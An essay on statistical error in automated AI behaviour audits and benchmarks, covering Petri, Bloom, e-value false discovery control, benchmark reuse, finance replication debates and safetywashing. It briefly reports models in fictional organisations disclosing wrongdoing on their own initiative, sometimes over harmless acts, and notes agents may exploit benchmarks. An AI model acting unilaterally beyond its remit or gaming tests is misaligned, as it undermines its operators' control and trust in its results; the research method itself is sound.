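Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is an automated auditor. A researcher gives it "seed instructions", short descriptions of situations to explore. For each seed, an auditor model converses with the target model, playing the user and inventing the tools and their outputs. It can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model then scores each transcript on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and Petri shows human readers the most concerning ones.

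Bloom starts from a behaviour that the researcher has already chosen (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). The tool works out what the behaviour involves, generates scenarios likely to elicit it, acts them out with the target model, and scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Its main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score at least 7. The paper recommends Petri for finding behaviours and Bloom for measuring how common they are. Anthropic has since combined the two in Petri 3.0 and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit.

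The family of tests in such a search is large and hard to define. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran 181 seeds with two auditor models, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and had three judges score each one. Its main results cover 12 qualities, so each target has 2,172 combinations of seed and quality in which to look for a striking result, before counting differences between auditors or judges.

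Even that count leaves out earlier choices. Anthropic advises seed writers to try their drafts on a few models, drop those unlikely to be informative and revise others after reading the transcripts. Bloom's users also adjust their scenarios before the final run. This is a sensible way to design a test, but it means the final scenarios depend partly on earlier results. Because they were chosen for their power to elicit the behaviour, a rate measured on them does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic therefore treats Petri's scores as meaningful mainly for comparing models, since the mix of seeds behind the absolute values is "largely arbitrary".

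### Examples and patterns

A single transcript can prove that a model is capable of a behaviour. If the behaviour is dangerous, that may be reason enough to investigate, and Anthropic considers such cases informative whatever the average scores. But one transcript cannot show under what conditions the behaviour will recur. If a model did something odd in 0.5% of conversations regardless of the scenario, there would be an 84% chance of seeing it at least once in 362 conversations, and the seed used in that conversation would have played no part in causing it.

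A *behaviour pattern* is a relationship between a kind of input and a kind of output. Anthropic's work on whistleblowing shows how to get from individual cases to a pattern. Using Petri, the researchers found several cases in which models, acting as agents inside fictional organisations, tried to disclose wrongdoing on their own initiative. They then changed one element of the scenario at a time. Models disclosed much less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less when the organisation's leaders were not complicit. Some models even tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy.

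Without a follow-up of this kind, a search can turn up patterns that are only noise. Suppose a model omits a safety warning from 20% of its answers on every topic, and an auditor asks it ten questions on each of 30 topics. There is a 63% chance that on at least one topic the model will omit the warning from half its answers or more. An auditor that reports the worst topic would then describe a weakness that doesn't exist. The same ten answers can't test whether the weakness is real, because the auditor chose the topic based on them.

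### How often uncorrected searches are wrong

Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured this problem in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They define a behaviour by the null hypothesis it contradicts. In one of their examples, the null is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. A behaviour discovery algorithm receives a target model, a limited number of queries and a set of possible hypotheses, and returns the nulls it rejects, which are called discoveries.

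They tested five ways of using a language model to search for behaviours, none of which included a statistical test:

- asking the target to describe its own behaviour
- spreading queries evenly over fixed categories
- sampling fewer categories repeatedly
- writing new edge cases in response to earlier answers
- running an "investigator" that keeps a research log and uses it to plan further queries

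The five tasks were harmless and fairly easy to score. The searchers looked for dishes whose recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, topics on which it does not hedge, prompts that yield cats of a particular colour, activities for which it mostly draws right-handed people, and visual patterns that it can or cannot mirror accurately. Three models were each used as the searcher on the recipe task, making seven setups in all.

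To check a reported behaviour, the team generated 100 fresh queries from its description, scored the answers and ran a statistical test. They counted the behaviour as a true discovery if the p-value was 0.05 or less. This check often misses weak effects. If the null hypothesis is that the behaviour occurs at most 20% of the time and the true rate is 25%, a test with 100 queries confirms the behaviour only about 28% of the time. The main estimate of the false discovery rate therefore doubles the share of reported behaviours with p-values above 0.5, because about half of p-values exceed 0.5 when the null is true.

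Madras and colleagues report false discovery rates of 0.4 to 0.95 for the uncorrected methods. Averaging their seven setups equally gives a range from 0.38 for the investigator to 0.82 for self-description. Individual results varied far more. On the recipe task, the method of writing new edge cases had a false discovery rate of 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the search and 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran it. Good results on one task are therefore weak evidence that a search method is reliable on another.

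The model that searched for behaviours also wrote the verification queries, and agents built the automatic graders. A grader that mis-scores "hedging" in the same way during both search and verification would confirm a false pattern. This risk is small when the grader only counts words, but it would be greater for deception or sycophancy, where a judge model has to interpret the answer.

### Evidence as winnings from a bet

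An automated search needs a measure of evidence that stays valid when earlier results determine what the search does next. An *e-value* has this property and is easiest to understand as the outcome of a bet against the null hypothesis.

Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model omits a safety warning from at most 20% of its answers. A bettor starts with $1 and repeatedly stakes a quarter of their current money on the next answer omitting the warning. A winning bet pays five times the stake, so an omission doubles the bettor's money and a warning reduces it to three-quarters. If the true rate is exactly 20%, each bet multiplies the money by 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1 on average, so the bettor expects to break even. At any lower rate, the bettor loses money on average. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null. The bettor's money is an example of an e-value, which is a non-negative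 number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null is true.

Under the null, the chance of turning $1 into $20 or more is at most 1 in 20, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject the null at the 5% level. Five omissions in ten answers give an e-value of 2⁵ × 0.75⁵, or about 7.6, which is too low to reject it. The ordinary p-value for the same ten answers is 0.03, which is low enough. For a single planned test, a p-value is often more likely to detect a real effect than an e-value.

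In return, the bettor can stop or continue at any point, because each new bet is fair whatever has happened so far. If ten more answers also contain five omissions, the two e-values multiply to about 58. Ramdas and Wang (2024) explain in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* why p-values from successive studies are harder to combine. The second study may exist only because the first looked promising, as when an auditor returns to its most promising leads, and this dependence can invalidate the combined result.

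### The eBH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to e-values. The adapted procedure, eBH, sorts the e-values of K hypotheses from largest to smallest and finds the largest rank k at which the e-value is at least K/(αk), where α is the target false discovery rate. It then rejects the nulls with the k largest e-values.

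The table shows an example with a target of 10%. The searcher has tested ten hypotheses, and the five that the table leaves out have e-values below 2.

| Rank | e-value | Threshold for 10 hypotheses | Threshold for 20 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 36 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 4 | 22 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 9 | 20 | 40 |

With ten hypotheses, the third e-value is the last to reach its threshold, so eBH yields three discoveries. The first e-value, 80, counts as a discovery even though it is below its threshold of 100.

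Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, eBH controls the false discovery rate no matter how the tests depend on one another, and the proof is short. If eBH makes k discoveries, each false one adds 1/k to the share of discoveries that are false. Every discovery has an e-value E of at least K/(αk), so 1/k is at most αE/K. For a true null, the expected value of E is at most 1, so each true null adds at most α/K to the expected false share. There are at most K true nulls, so the total is at most α. The proof uses only the average of each e-value, which dependence between e-values does not change.

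Madras and colleagues added eBH to the five search methods. Each method used half its queries to search and the other half to test its proposals on fresh answers. The team converted each proposal's p-value, p, into an e-value with the formula κp^(κ−1), where κ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen beforehand. With κ = 0.5, for example, a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of only 5.

With a 10% target, the average false discovery rate on text tasks fell to 2% or less for every method. On image tasks the averages ranged from 7% to 19%, and self-description still reached 29% on the handedness task. The team suspects that some proposals there were not valid, testable hypotheses, a problem that a statistical procedure cannot correct.

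The number of true discoveries fell by 36% on average for the same number of queries. Methods that found strong patterns lost few of them. The investigator's confirmed discoveries on the hedging task fell only from 6.20 to 6.15 per run, while evenly spread queries lost about three-quarters of theirs on text tasks.

### Testing an unknown number of behaviours

The last column of the table shows one reason for such losses. K must be fixed before the search, so a cautious evaluator chooses the largest number of hypotheses that the budget allows. If that number is 20 and the searcher tests only 10, every threshold is twice as high as it would be with K set to 10. None of the e-values in the example would then pass, so all three discoveries would be lost.

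Correcting for the number of hypotheses actually tested, K, is not guaranteed to be valid if K is counted after the search. If a false hypothesis gets a lucky early result, the searcher may use its remaining queries on that hypothesis and test fewer others. This lowers the thresholds just when the e-value for a false hypothesis is high. We can therefore no longer treat K as a constant in the proof.

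Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, limits this feedback. In each round, a language-model agent chooses a new hypothesis or returns to an old one. The software sends a batch of queries, converts the resulting p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into that hypothesis's running product. The agent must fix the statistical test and null hypothesis before the first query. When the budget runs out, DISCO applies eBH using the number of hypotheses it tested.

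The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- **Freezing.** Testing of a hypothesis ends when its e-value reaches a preset ceiling or after a preset number of rounds. The experiments used a ceiling of 50 and a maximum of three rounds.
- **Coarse feedback.** The model that chooses hypotheses sees only which broad band each e-value falls in. It does not see the target's answers.
- **Known behaviour under the null.** The distribution of p-values is known for true nulls, which the software can ensure by adding a small amount of randomness.
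- **No memory.** The target's answer depends only on the current query. This would fail for an agent that carries notes from one test to the next.

With these restrictions, a false hypothesis can affect the choice of what to test only through its band. DISCO simulates how e-values behave under the null and adjusts the eBH target to allow for what the bands reveal. In the version used for the main experiments, the guarantee is conditional on no false hypothesis reaching the ceiling. DISCO calculates that this condition held with a probability of at least 96% on average for text tasks and 98% for image tasks. Allowing for cases where it fails, the worst-case false discovery rate is a few percentage points above the 10% target.

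DISCO averaged 7.1 confirmed discoveries per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks. A similar method that set K to the maximum averaged 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated false discovery rate was 1% or less for both, far below the target. The coarse feedback does not seem to have hurt DISCO's results. A variant in which the searcher could see exact e-values and summaries of the answers, but did not get the looser thresholds, found fewer patterns on text tasks and about as many on image tasks.

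However, these tasks were not a hard test of error control. A simple rule that accepted any hypothesis with an e-value above 10, regardless of how many the searcher had tried, averaged 7.9 and 5.9 confirmed discoveries, also with an estimated false discovery rate of about 1%. The same rule exceeded its target error rate in an artificial search where real patterns were rare. A correction matters most when few of the proposed behaviours are real, as may well be true of severe misbehaviour in a well-trained model.

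### Choosing the best version on a reused benchmark

Developers face a related problem when they use one benchmark to choose among many prompts, models or agents. Suppose ten versions of an agent would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly. On a benchmark of 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average score about 73% on the benchmark but only 70% on new questions. This upward bias, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*, arises because good luck on the benchmark's questions helped that version win. Versions tested on the same questions share some of their luck, so the bias is usually smaller than in this example, but it grows with the number of versions.

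*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, using two methods of searching for better prompts. The winning prompt's score exceeded the paper's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method. The reference is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and with the paper's settings a prompt that scores five points higher gets only about 5% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the shortlist's plain average, so the gap overstates the curse, because a winner can beat that average by being a better prompt.

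Another of their comparisons isolates the bias more closely. They chose the best prompt on half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and averaged over ten random splits. The results were 0.7 to 0.9 points below the winner's score. This bias is small but larger than some gaps between neighbouring entries on public leaderboards. Their method, SIREN, also separates choosing from scoring, and it widens the error bars to account for the choice.

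Self-improving agents make the reuse of test questions harder to correct for, because each new version builds on the results of earlier ones. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) identify three sources of false improvements: picking the best of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and designing new candidates in response to earlier results on the same questions. Standard corrections cover the first two but not the third, because they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

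Under the REUSE method, the agent learns only which candidate, if any, was accepted in each round, and sees no scores. It can therefore learn about the benchmark only from the sequence of decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted. With eight candidates per round and two earlier acceptances, an agent entering round 11 could have seen any of 2,880 sequences. Each sequence determines the next eight candidates without further use of the benchmark, which gives 23,040 possible comparisons. REUSE corrects for all of them, so it covers whichever ones are made.

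It also divides the permitted error between rounds, so later improvements must meet a much stricter threshold than early ones. With a total of 5%, each comparison in this example has a permitted error of about one in 730 million, compared with one in 640 in the first round.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an agent that revised a program for classifying forest cover over 200 rounds. They repeated the experiment 30 times and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate examples. The results below are for a benchmark of 2,000 examples.

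| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted changes per run | False improvements in 30 runs | Final true gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Uncorrected test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Error split evenly over all planned tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

About 19% of the changes accepted on the highest score were not improvements, yet the final program was as good as REUSE's. The final program's benchmark gain overstated its true gain by only 0.43 points. These errors mattered little here for a developer who cares only about the final program. They matter more when each accepted change is used as evidence for a claim, such as that a new training method reduces deception.

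An ordinary significance test removed most of the false improvements, and the evenly split correction removed them all. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that designing candidates around earlier results caused errors that a standard correction would have missed. The case for guarding against such errors is mainly mathematical. A stronger agent might also exploit a benchmark more effectively than Qwen2.5-7B, the small model used here.

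Safety research has begun to use similar loops. Anthropic has tested agents that propose ways to correct ten alignment failures, and it cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment. REUSE would not remove that concern. It can show that a change improves performance on the kind of task the benchmark was drawn from, but real behaviour may not improve as well.

### Certified patterns and new names

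A discovery certified by eBH or DISCO is also specific to the setup that produced it. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern may not hold for prompts generated in another way. Gupta and colleagues found that changing the setup can make a large difference. They instructed a model to become steadily more peppy during a conversation and compared it with an uninstructed one on Bloom's ten-point scale. The instructed model scored about six points higher when Claude Opus 4.1 acted out the scenarios, but about one point higher when GPT-5 did.

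A certificate also doesn't show that a pattern is distinct from the others. DISCO confirmed about 13 patterns per run on the handedness task. Separate patterns for writing, throwing and painting could all be real and still reflect a single tendency to draw right-handed people. Such near-duplicates also make the false discovery rate look better. If a search reports one false pattern and ten versions of one real pattern, about 9% of its discoveries are false, but half of its distinct patterns are. A confirmed pattern deserves a new name only if it adds to existing measures.

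## Estimating how many published findings are false

Researchers can correct for the number of tests they run, but readers see only the results that researchers chose to publish and have to estimate what share of those are false. Financial economists have argued about this share for more than a decade. One team concluded that most published findings are probably false, while another economist, using some of the same evidence, concluded that at least three-quarters are true.

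### The case for a higher hurdle

Economists typically test a return factor by forming a portfolio that buys the stocks with the highest values of some characteristic and sells those with the lowest. The t-statistic is the portfolio's average return divided by the standard error of that average. If the true average is zero, the t-statistic will be above 2.0 or below -2.0 by chance about 5% of the time, which is why 2.0 was the customary threshold.

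Harvey and colleagues argued that a t-statistic cutoff of 2.0 is too low for a field that has tried hundreds of factors on largely the same stock returns. They first applied the standard corrections as if their catalogue of 316 factors included every test. They knew the catalogue was incomplete, so they also estimated how many tests were missing.

The estimate assumes that the t-statistics of all factors ever tried follow an exponential curve, on which small values are common and large ones progressively rarer. It also assumes that every result above 2.57 appears in the catalogue, while weaker results may be missing. The catalogue contains 238 factors above 2.57, and they exceed it by 2.07 on average. On an exponential curve, the average excess over any cutoff equals the average of the whole curve, so 2.07 is also the estimated average for all tried factors, published or not. The share of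 the curve below 2.57 is then

1 − e^(−2.57/2.07) ≈ 71%.

The 238 visible factors are the remaining 29%, which implies that researchers tried about 820 factors in total. The table shows the t-statistic hurdle that each correction sets, with and without the missing tests. The number of failures is how many of the 296 factors that were significant by the usual standard fall short of the first set of hurdles.

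| Correction | Error limit | Hurdle if the catalogue is complete | Failures among 296 factors | Hurdle with missing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 5% family-wise | 3.78 | 158 | 4.01 |
| Holm | 5% family-wise | 3.64 | 142 | 3.96 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 1% false discovery rate | 3.39 | 132 | 3.68 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 5% false discovery rate | 2.78 | 80 | 3.18 |

Because these corrections allow for the worst possible dependence between tests, Harvey and colleagues built a second model that includes the correlation between factors' returns. It assumes that some of the factors researchers tried have a true average return of zero and the rest have a positive one, and that half of the results with t-statistics between 1.96 and 2.57 are missing. With a correlation of 0.2, roughly the level they considered plausible, the model estimates that researchers tried 1,378 factors, 44%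 of which have a true average return of zero. Keeping the false discovery rate at 1% then requires a t-statistic of 2.95.

Their recommended hurdle of 3.0 is thus near the low end of the estimates, and they presented it as a minimum. They accepted that a factor derived from economic theory could have a lower hurdle than one found by searching through data, but they considered 2.0 too low even for a theory-based factor.

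The 3.0 threshold has since become a convention. *Beyond Prompting* (2026), which describes an AI system that searches for factors, adopts it to account for the thousands of regressions its search implies. A worthless factor's t-statistic passes 3.0 by chance about once in 370 tries, so 5,000 worthless candidates would produce about 14 false discoveries. Whether 3.0 is strict enough depends on how many real factors the search finds alongside them.

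### An upper bound from one number

Harvey and colleagues wrote that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. Chen (2021) reached the opposite conclusion with a one-line calculation in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*.

Suppose that a factor counts as a finding if |t|, the size of its t-statistic regardless of sign, is above 2. By Bayes' rule, the false discovery rate is approximately

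(chance that a false factor passes 2) × (share of tested factors that are false) / (share of tested factors that pass 2).

The first term is 5% if economists calculate their t-statistics correctly. Nobody knows the second term, but it cannot be more than 1. Replacing it with 1 gives an upper bound:

false discovery rate ≤ 5% / (share of all tests with |t| above 2).

For example, if 1,000 tested factors were all false, about 50 would pass by luck. If 330 actually pass, at most about 50 of them, or 15%, passed by luck.

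The denominator has to include unpublished tests, so Chen looked for a pessimistic substitute. In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024) had mechanically combined about 240 accounting variables into 29,000 ratios and built a trading strategy on each. About 33% of the strategies had |t| above 2. Chen argued that researchers guided by theory should succeed at least as often as this blind search. The bound is then 5%/0.33, or about 15%.

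A refinement by the statistician John Storey replaces the assumption that every tested factor could be false with an upper limit estimated from the data. A strategy with no true return has a t-statistic between −0.5 and 0.5 about 38.3% of the time. Only 21.5% of the mined strategies fell in that range. Even if all of those were false, false strategies would make up at most 21.5/38.3, or 56%, of the total. Multiplying the earlier bound by 0.56 reduces it to about 9%.

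Chen also calculated bounds from published t-statistics, using the same kind of exponential curve as Harvey and colleagues. Five collections of published factors gave bounds between 10% and 32%, with 12% for Harvey and colleagues' catalogue.

The result is more sensitive to how economists build the portfolios. The 15% and 9% bounds are for portfolios that hold equal amounts of every selected stock, the most common method in this literature. If the portfolios instead hold stocks in proportion to company value, only 10.7% of the mined strategies have t-statistics beyond 2, and the simple bound rises to 47% and the refined one to 41%. Both bounds still imply that most findings are true, but by a much smaller margin. Adjusting these returns for the market and other established factors lowers the refined bound to between 20% and 31%. Given the difference between the two weighting methods, much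 of the predictability seems to come from small companies, whose shares are expensive to trade.

The bound also assumes that researchers do at least as well as a blind search. This seems about right for stock returns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann found that peer-reviewed predictors did about as well as mined ones, with both keeping about half of their predictive power after the period in which they were discovered.

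### "Insignificant" and "false"

In a draft dated March 2024, Chen attributed the conflict mainly to the meaning of "false". Harvey and colleagues supported their conclusion by counting the factors that fail each correction. Of the counts in their table, only the 158 Bonferroni failures (53%) are a majority. But a factor that fails Bonferroni is not necessarily false. A factor with a t-statistic of 3.5 misses the hurdle of 3.78, yet a factor with no true return would reach 3.5 only about once in 2,000 tries. When Chen simulated Harvey and colleagues' second model, some factors that failed Bonferroni had true returns of 0.75% a month or more.

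The second model implies a low false discovery rate. If 44% of the 1,378 factors tried (about 610) have no true return, about 31 of those would pass the usual hurdle by luck. The model has 353 factors above that hurdle, so about 9% of them are false. Chen got the same figure by simulation.

The 9% is a rough estimate because it depends on the assumption that half of the borderline results are missing. Harvey and colleagues also reported estimates for the case in which two-thirds are missing. In that case, the number of factors tried nearly doubles to 2,696, and 72% of them have no true return. The same arithmetic gives about 97 false findings out of roughly 410, or 24%. We cannot tell from the published results which assumption is better, because the two cases differ only in unobserved results. In both cases, the estimated share of false findings is well below half.

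Chen seems to be right about the literature as a whole, but that does not make a t-statistic of 2.0 a good hurdle for a new claim. In the version of the model that implies 9% of factors are false overall, about a quarter of those with t-statistics between 2.0 and 2.3 are false, compared with about 1% of those above 2.95. A reader should doubt a single new factor with a t-statistic of 2.1 much more than the overall rate suggests.

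### What counts as a replication

Another way to estimate the share of false findings is to retest them. Three well-known attempts in finance reached seemingly incompatible conclusions, partly because they used different definitions of success.

Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 published anomalies, which are patterns in stock returns that standard models do not explain. They used the same method for all of them, one that limits the influence of very small companies, and counted an anomaly as replicated if its |t| was at least 1.96. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) reports that 65% failed, and that 82% failed when the threshold was raised to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing.

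These failures are not all false findings. Many of the original studies gave small companies the same weight as large ones, so an anomaly that exists mainly among small companies can fail this test even if the original result was correct. A real effect can also fail because it is weak. If every anomaly were real but had an expected t-statistic of 1.6, about 64% would fall below the 1.96 cutoff by chance. The 65% failure rate is strong evidence that many anomalies are smaller or less widespread than published, but it is a poor guide to how many do not exist.

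McLean and Pontiff (2016) measured how much of the return from 97 published predictors persisted outside the original samples, rather than relying on a pass mark. Returns were 26% lower after the original sample ended and 58% lower after publication. If every predictor had been due to luck, returns should have fallen by about 100%. Harvey and colleagues pointed out that an earlier version of the study, which covered 82 anomalies, had dropped ten whose original performance it could not reproduce. Counting those as complete failures would have made the average decline larger.

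The larger decline after publication could also occur because investors learn about a pattern and trade on it until the return shrinks. A finding can therefore be true when published and disappear later. The same problem arises in AI evaluation if developers train new models to avoid a behaviour that a benchmark has made public. The absence of the behaviour in a later model is then weak evidence of whether the original finding was correct. A proper replication would have to test the original model with fresh prompts.

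Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023), in *Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?*, used a Bayesian model to estimate the returns of all factors together. The model pulls each estimate toward zero and toward the average of related factors, and it moves the noisiest estimates the most. They counted a factor as replicated if zero lay outside the range of plausible values for its return after this adjustment, and most factors did replicate. According to Chen, their estimates imply a false discovery rate of around 10%.

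The corrections described earlier make each test harder to pass as more tests are added, whereas in the Bayesian model additional factors can strengthen the evidence for existing ones. If many related factors earn positive returns in several countries, a new member of the group is more likely to be real. This inference is reasonable if the related factors supply independent evidence, but much less so if they are versions of the same calculation on the same data.

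### Results that come from a search

All of these estimates need information about how researchers arrived at the published results. *The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) proved that when results come from search and selection, reported in-sample statistics (those computed on the same data researchers used to find the results) cannot determine the false discovery rate on their own.

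A journal article could report a t-statistic of 3.2 from one planned test or from the best of 1,000 worthless variations, since the best of that many independent tries will usually exceed 3. When researchers report only the best of several versions, a false factor passes the usual significance threshold more than 5% of the time, so the 5% in Chen's formula is too low for the results they publish.

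*False discovery rate in finance* (2026), a blog post about the paper, adds that lower bounds calculated by López de Prado and Fabozzi suggest that most reported discoveries are false. That would contradict Chen. It is also hard to reconcile with evidence that published predictors kept a substantial part of their returns in later periods. The proof concerns only in-sample statistics, which lack the information that data from later periods provide.

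### An illustration for AI benchmarks

Nobody has the data to calculate Chen's bound for AI evaluations, so these numbers are hypothetical. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 behaviours and 600 of them (60%) have a p-value below 0.05. Even if every null hypothesis were true, only about 50 results would be significant by chance, so at most about 50 of the 600 findings are false. This gives a bound of 5%/0.60, or 8.3%.

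The 60% must be a share of all behaviours tested. Suppose teams test 500 behaviours but report only 100, of which 60 are significant. A reader who used only the reported results would again calculate a bound of 8.3%. If 20 of the 400 unreported tests were also significant, the significant share of all tests would be 80 out of 500, or 16%, and the bound would be 31%.

The p-values also have to be valid, which may be the harder condition to meet in AI evaluations. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts written from 100 templates, treating the prompts as independent would give a "significant" result for about 67% of behaviours with no true effect, so a 60% success rate would be no evidence that any of the findings was real. Even if the shared templates only doubled the variance, 17% of such behaviours would appear significant, and the bound would rise from 8.3% to 28%. A biased judge model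 could have a similar effect.

Testing the null hypothesis that a model *never* shows a behaviour would make the bound misleadingly low. Nearly all such tests reject the null, which lowers the bound towards 5% without making the findings any more useful.

### What a real estimate would need

The most important missing number is how many behaviours evaluators have tested, including those they abandoned or left out of their papers. A record of these tests would need to list, for each behaviour, the null hypothesis, the date the team committed to it, and every version of the test the team tried.

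A list of which tests passed is enough for the simple bound, but Storey's refinement requires the exact p-values because it compares the number close to zero with the number expected from chance. For others to recalculate the p-values, the evaluators would also have to release scores for individual prompts and identify which prompts share a template.

Much of this material probably exists, because automated auditing software can record each scenario it generates and each score it assigns. An economist who tried a factor in 1995, by contrast, may have kept no record. But AI developers have little reason to publish evaluations that found nothing, and some reason not to publish those that found something embarrassing.

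Published benchmark papers cannot supply the data for this estimate. Harvey and colleagues could fit a curve to their catalogue because nearly every finance paper reports a t-statistic. Most of the AI benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed contain no statistical tests or uncertainty estimates for their comparisons.

A more direct method, which does not require the unreported tests, is for an independent team to retest a random sample of published findings on fresh prompts, using the same models. If 9 of 100 findings were false, the 95% interval for the share of false findings in the whole literature would run from about 4% to 16%. Each new test would have to be large enough to detect real but small effects, or the team would mistake them for false findings.

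### True findings can still be duplicates

Even a false discovery rate of zero would not show that the findings are distinct. Of the 29,000 mined strategies, about 9,400 had |t| above 2, and the 9% bound implies that at least 8,500 of those have real average returns. All of them are built from about 240 accounting variables, so many of the ratios must be closely related and can't be 8,500 separate explanations of stock returns.

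Harvey and colleagues ran into the same problem with their own estimate. Their second model implied that more than half of the factors tried were real, far more than they thought plausible as separate sources of risk. They noted that p-values cannot shorten such a list. If 50 factors all have t-statistics above 3.0 and the weakest genuine factor has a t-statistic of 3.0, statistical significance gives no reason to remove any. By contrast, analyses of how stock returns move together suggest perhaps five common sources of movement.

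A true finding can also have the wrong explanation. Chen and colleagues found that predictors with a peer-reviewed explanation based on risk did worse in later periods than other predictors. The returns may have been real in the original data, but the published explanation for them was apparently a poor guide to whether they would last.

The same applies to the measures of overreach, scope adherence and authorization alignment described at the start. Each could show large differences between models, with valid p-values on fresh prompts. These would count as three true findings in a false discovery rate, even if all three measures ranked the models in the same order.

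## Checking a safety score against general capability

The most common suspicion about a new safety score is that it mainly measures general capability. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and researchers often use it in experiments on truthfulness and deception. But a model can also do well on it by knowing more facts. In that case, larger models will look more truthful even if nobody has worked on their truthfulness.

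*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting every new safety evaluation's correlation with general capability. The title refers to presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety.

### How the check works

The check needs a *capability index*, one number that summarises a model's results on many capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues used models' scores on 12 such benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, medicine, common sense and logic. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to the same mean and spread, then found the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model. A model's index is its value for this sum.

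They did this separately for 26 chat models, trained to follow instructions, and 27 base models without that training. All were open models from families such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The index captured 71% of the variation in the 12 columns for chat models and 78% for base models. Among the chat models, the index ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

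The last step is to test the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer, and correlate their scores with the index. Ren and colleagues used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, and treated anything below 0.40 as low. By comparison, the 12 capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at about 0.8.

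### Which benchmarks tracked capability

| What a high score is meant to show | Benchmark | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Moral judgement | ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Helpfulness in conversation | MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Equal treatment of social groups | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 | 0.14 |
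| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| No stereotyping when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous) | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Ethical conduct in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 | −0.48 |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 | −0.93 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability, and considered some of these cases of the jangle fallacy. The fraction depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. QuALITY is a reading test that researchers use in experiments on supervising AI, so its scores unsurprisingly follow capability. The results for TruthfulQA and ETHICS are more informative, because their names imply that they measure something other than capability.

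AdvGLUE clearly shows that a benchmark with a new name may not measure anything new. It alters questions from GLUE, an ordinary language test, in ways meant to cause errors. Its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the capability index, compared with 0.62 for the unaltered questions, so the alterations did not separate robustness from ability.

Benchmark designers can't always prevent misuse of their benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions whose context provides the answer. The designers added these for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on the added questions have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind nevertheless reported these scores as a safety metric.

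Scores on tests of moral knowledge tended to correlate positively with general capability, while scores on tests of moral conduct tended to correlate negatively. This fits the distinction between capabilities and propensities, but Ren and colleagues warn against relying on it without measuring the correlation. Their main criticism of the field is that plausible arguments had poorly predicted which benchmarks would correlate with capability.

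A strong negative correlation with capability counts against safetywashing but still indicates redundancy. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which wrong answers count as safe. A developer cannot improve that score merely by building a more capable model, so Ren and colleagues consider it unlikely to mislead anyone about progress. Yet capability predicts WMDP scores about as well as it predicts QuALITY scores. Redundancy depends on the size of the correlation, whatever its sign, so by that standard the −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which Ren and colleagues call low, is moderately high.

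### How the scoring rule can bring capability in

Sometimes the mathematics of a score explains the correlation. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). If a model always states confidence c and is right a share a of the time, its Brier score is

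(a − c)² + a(1 − a).

Only the first term measures calibration. The second shrinks as a strong model becomes more accurate. A perfectly calibrated model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time but always claims certainty gets a better (lower) score of 0.05, even though its calibration is worse.

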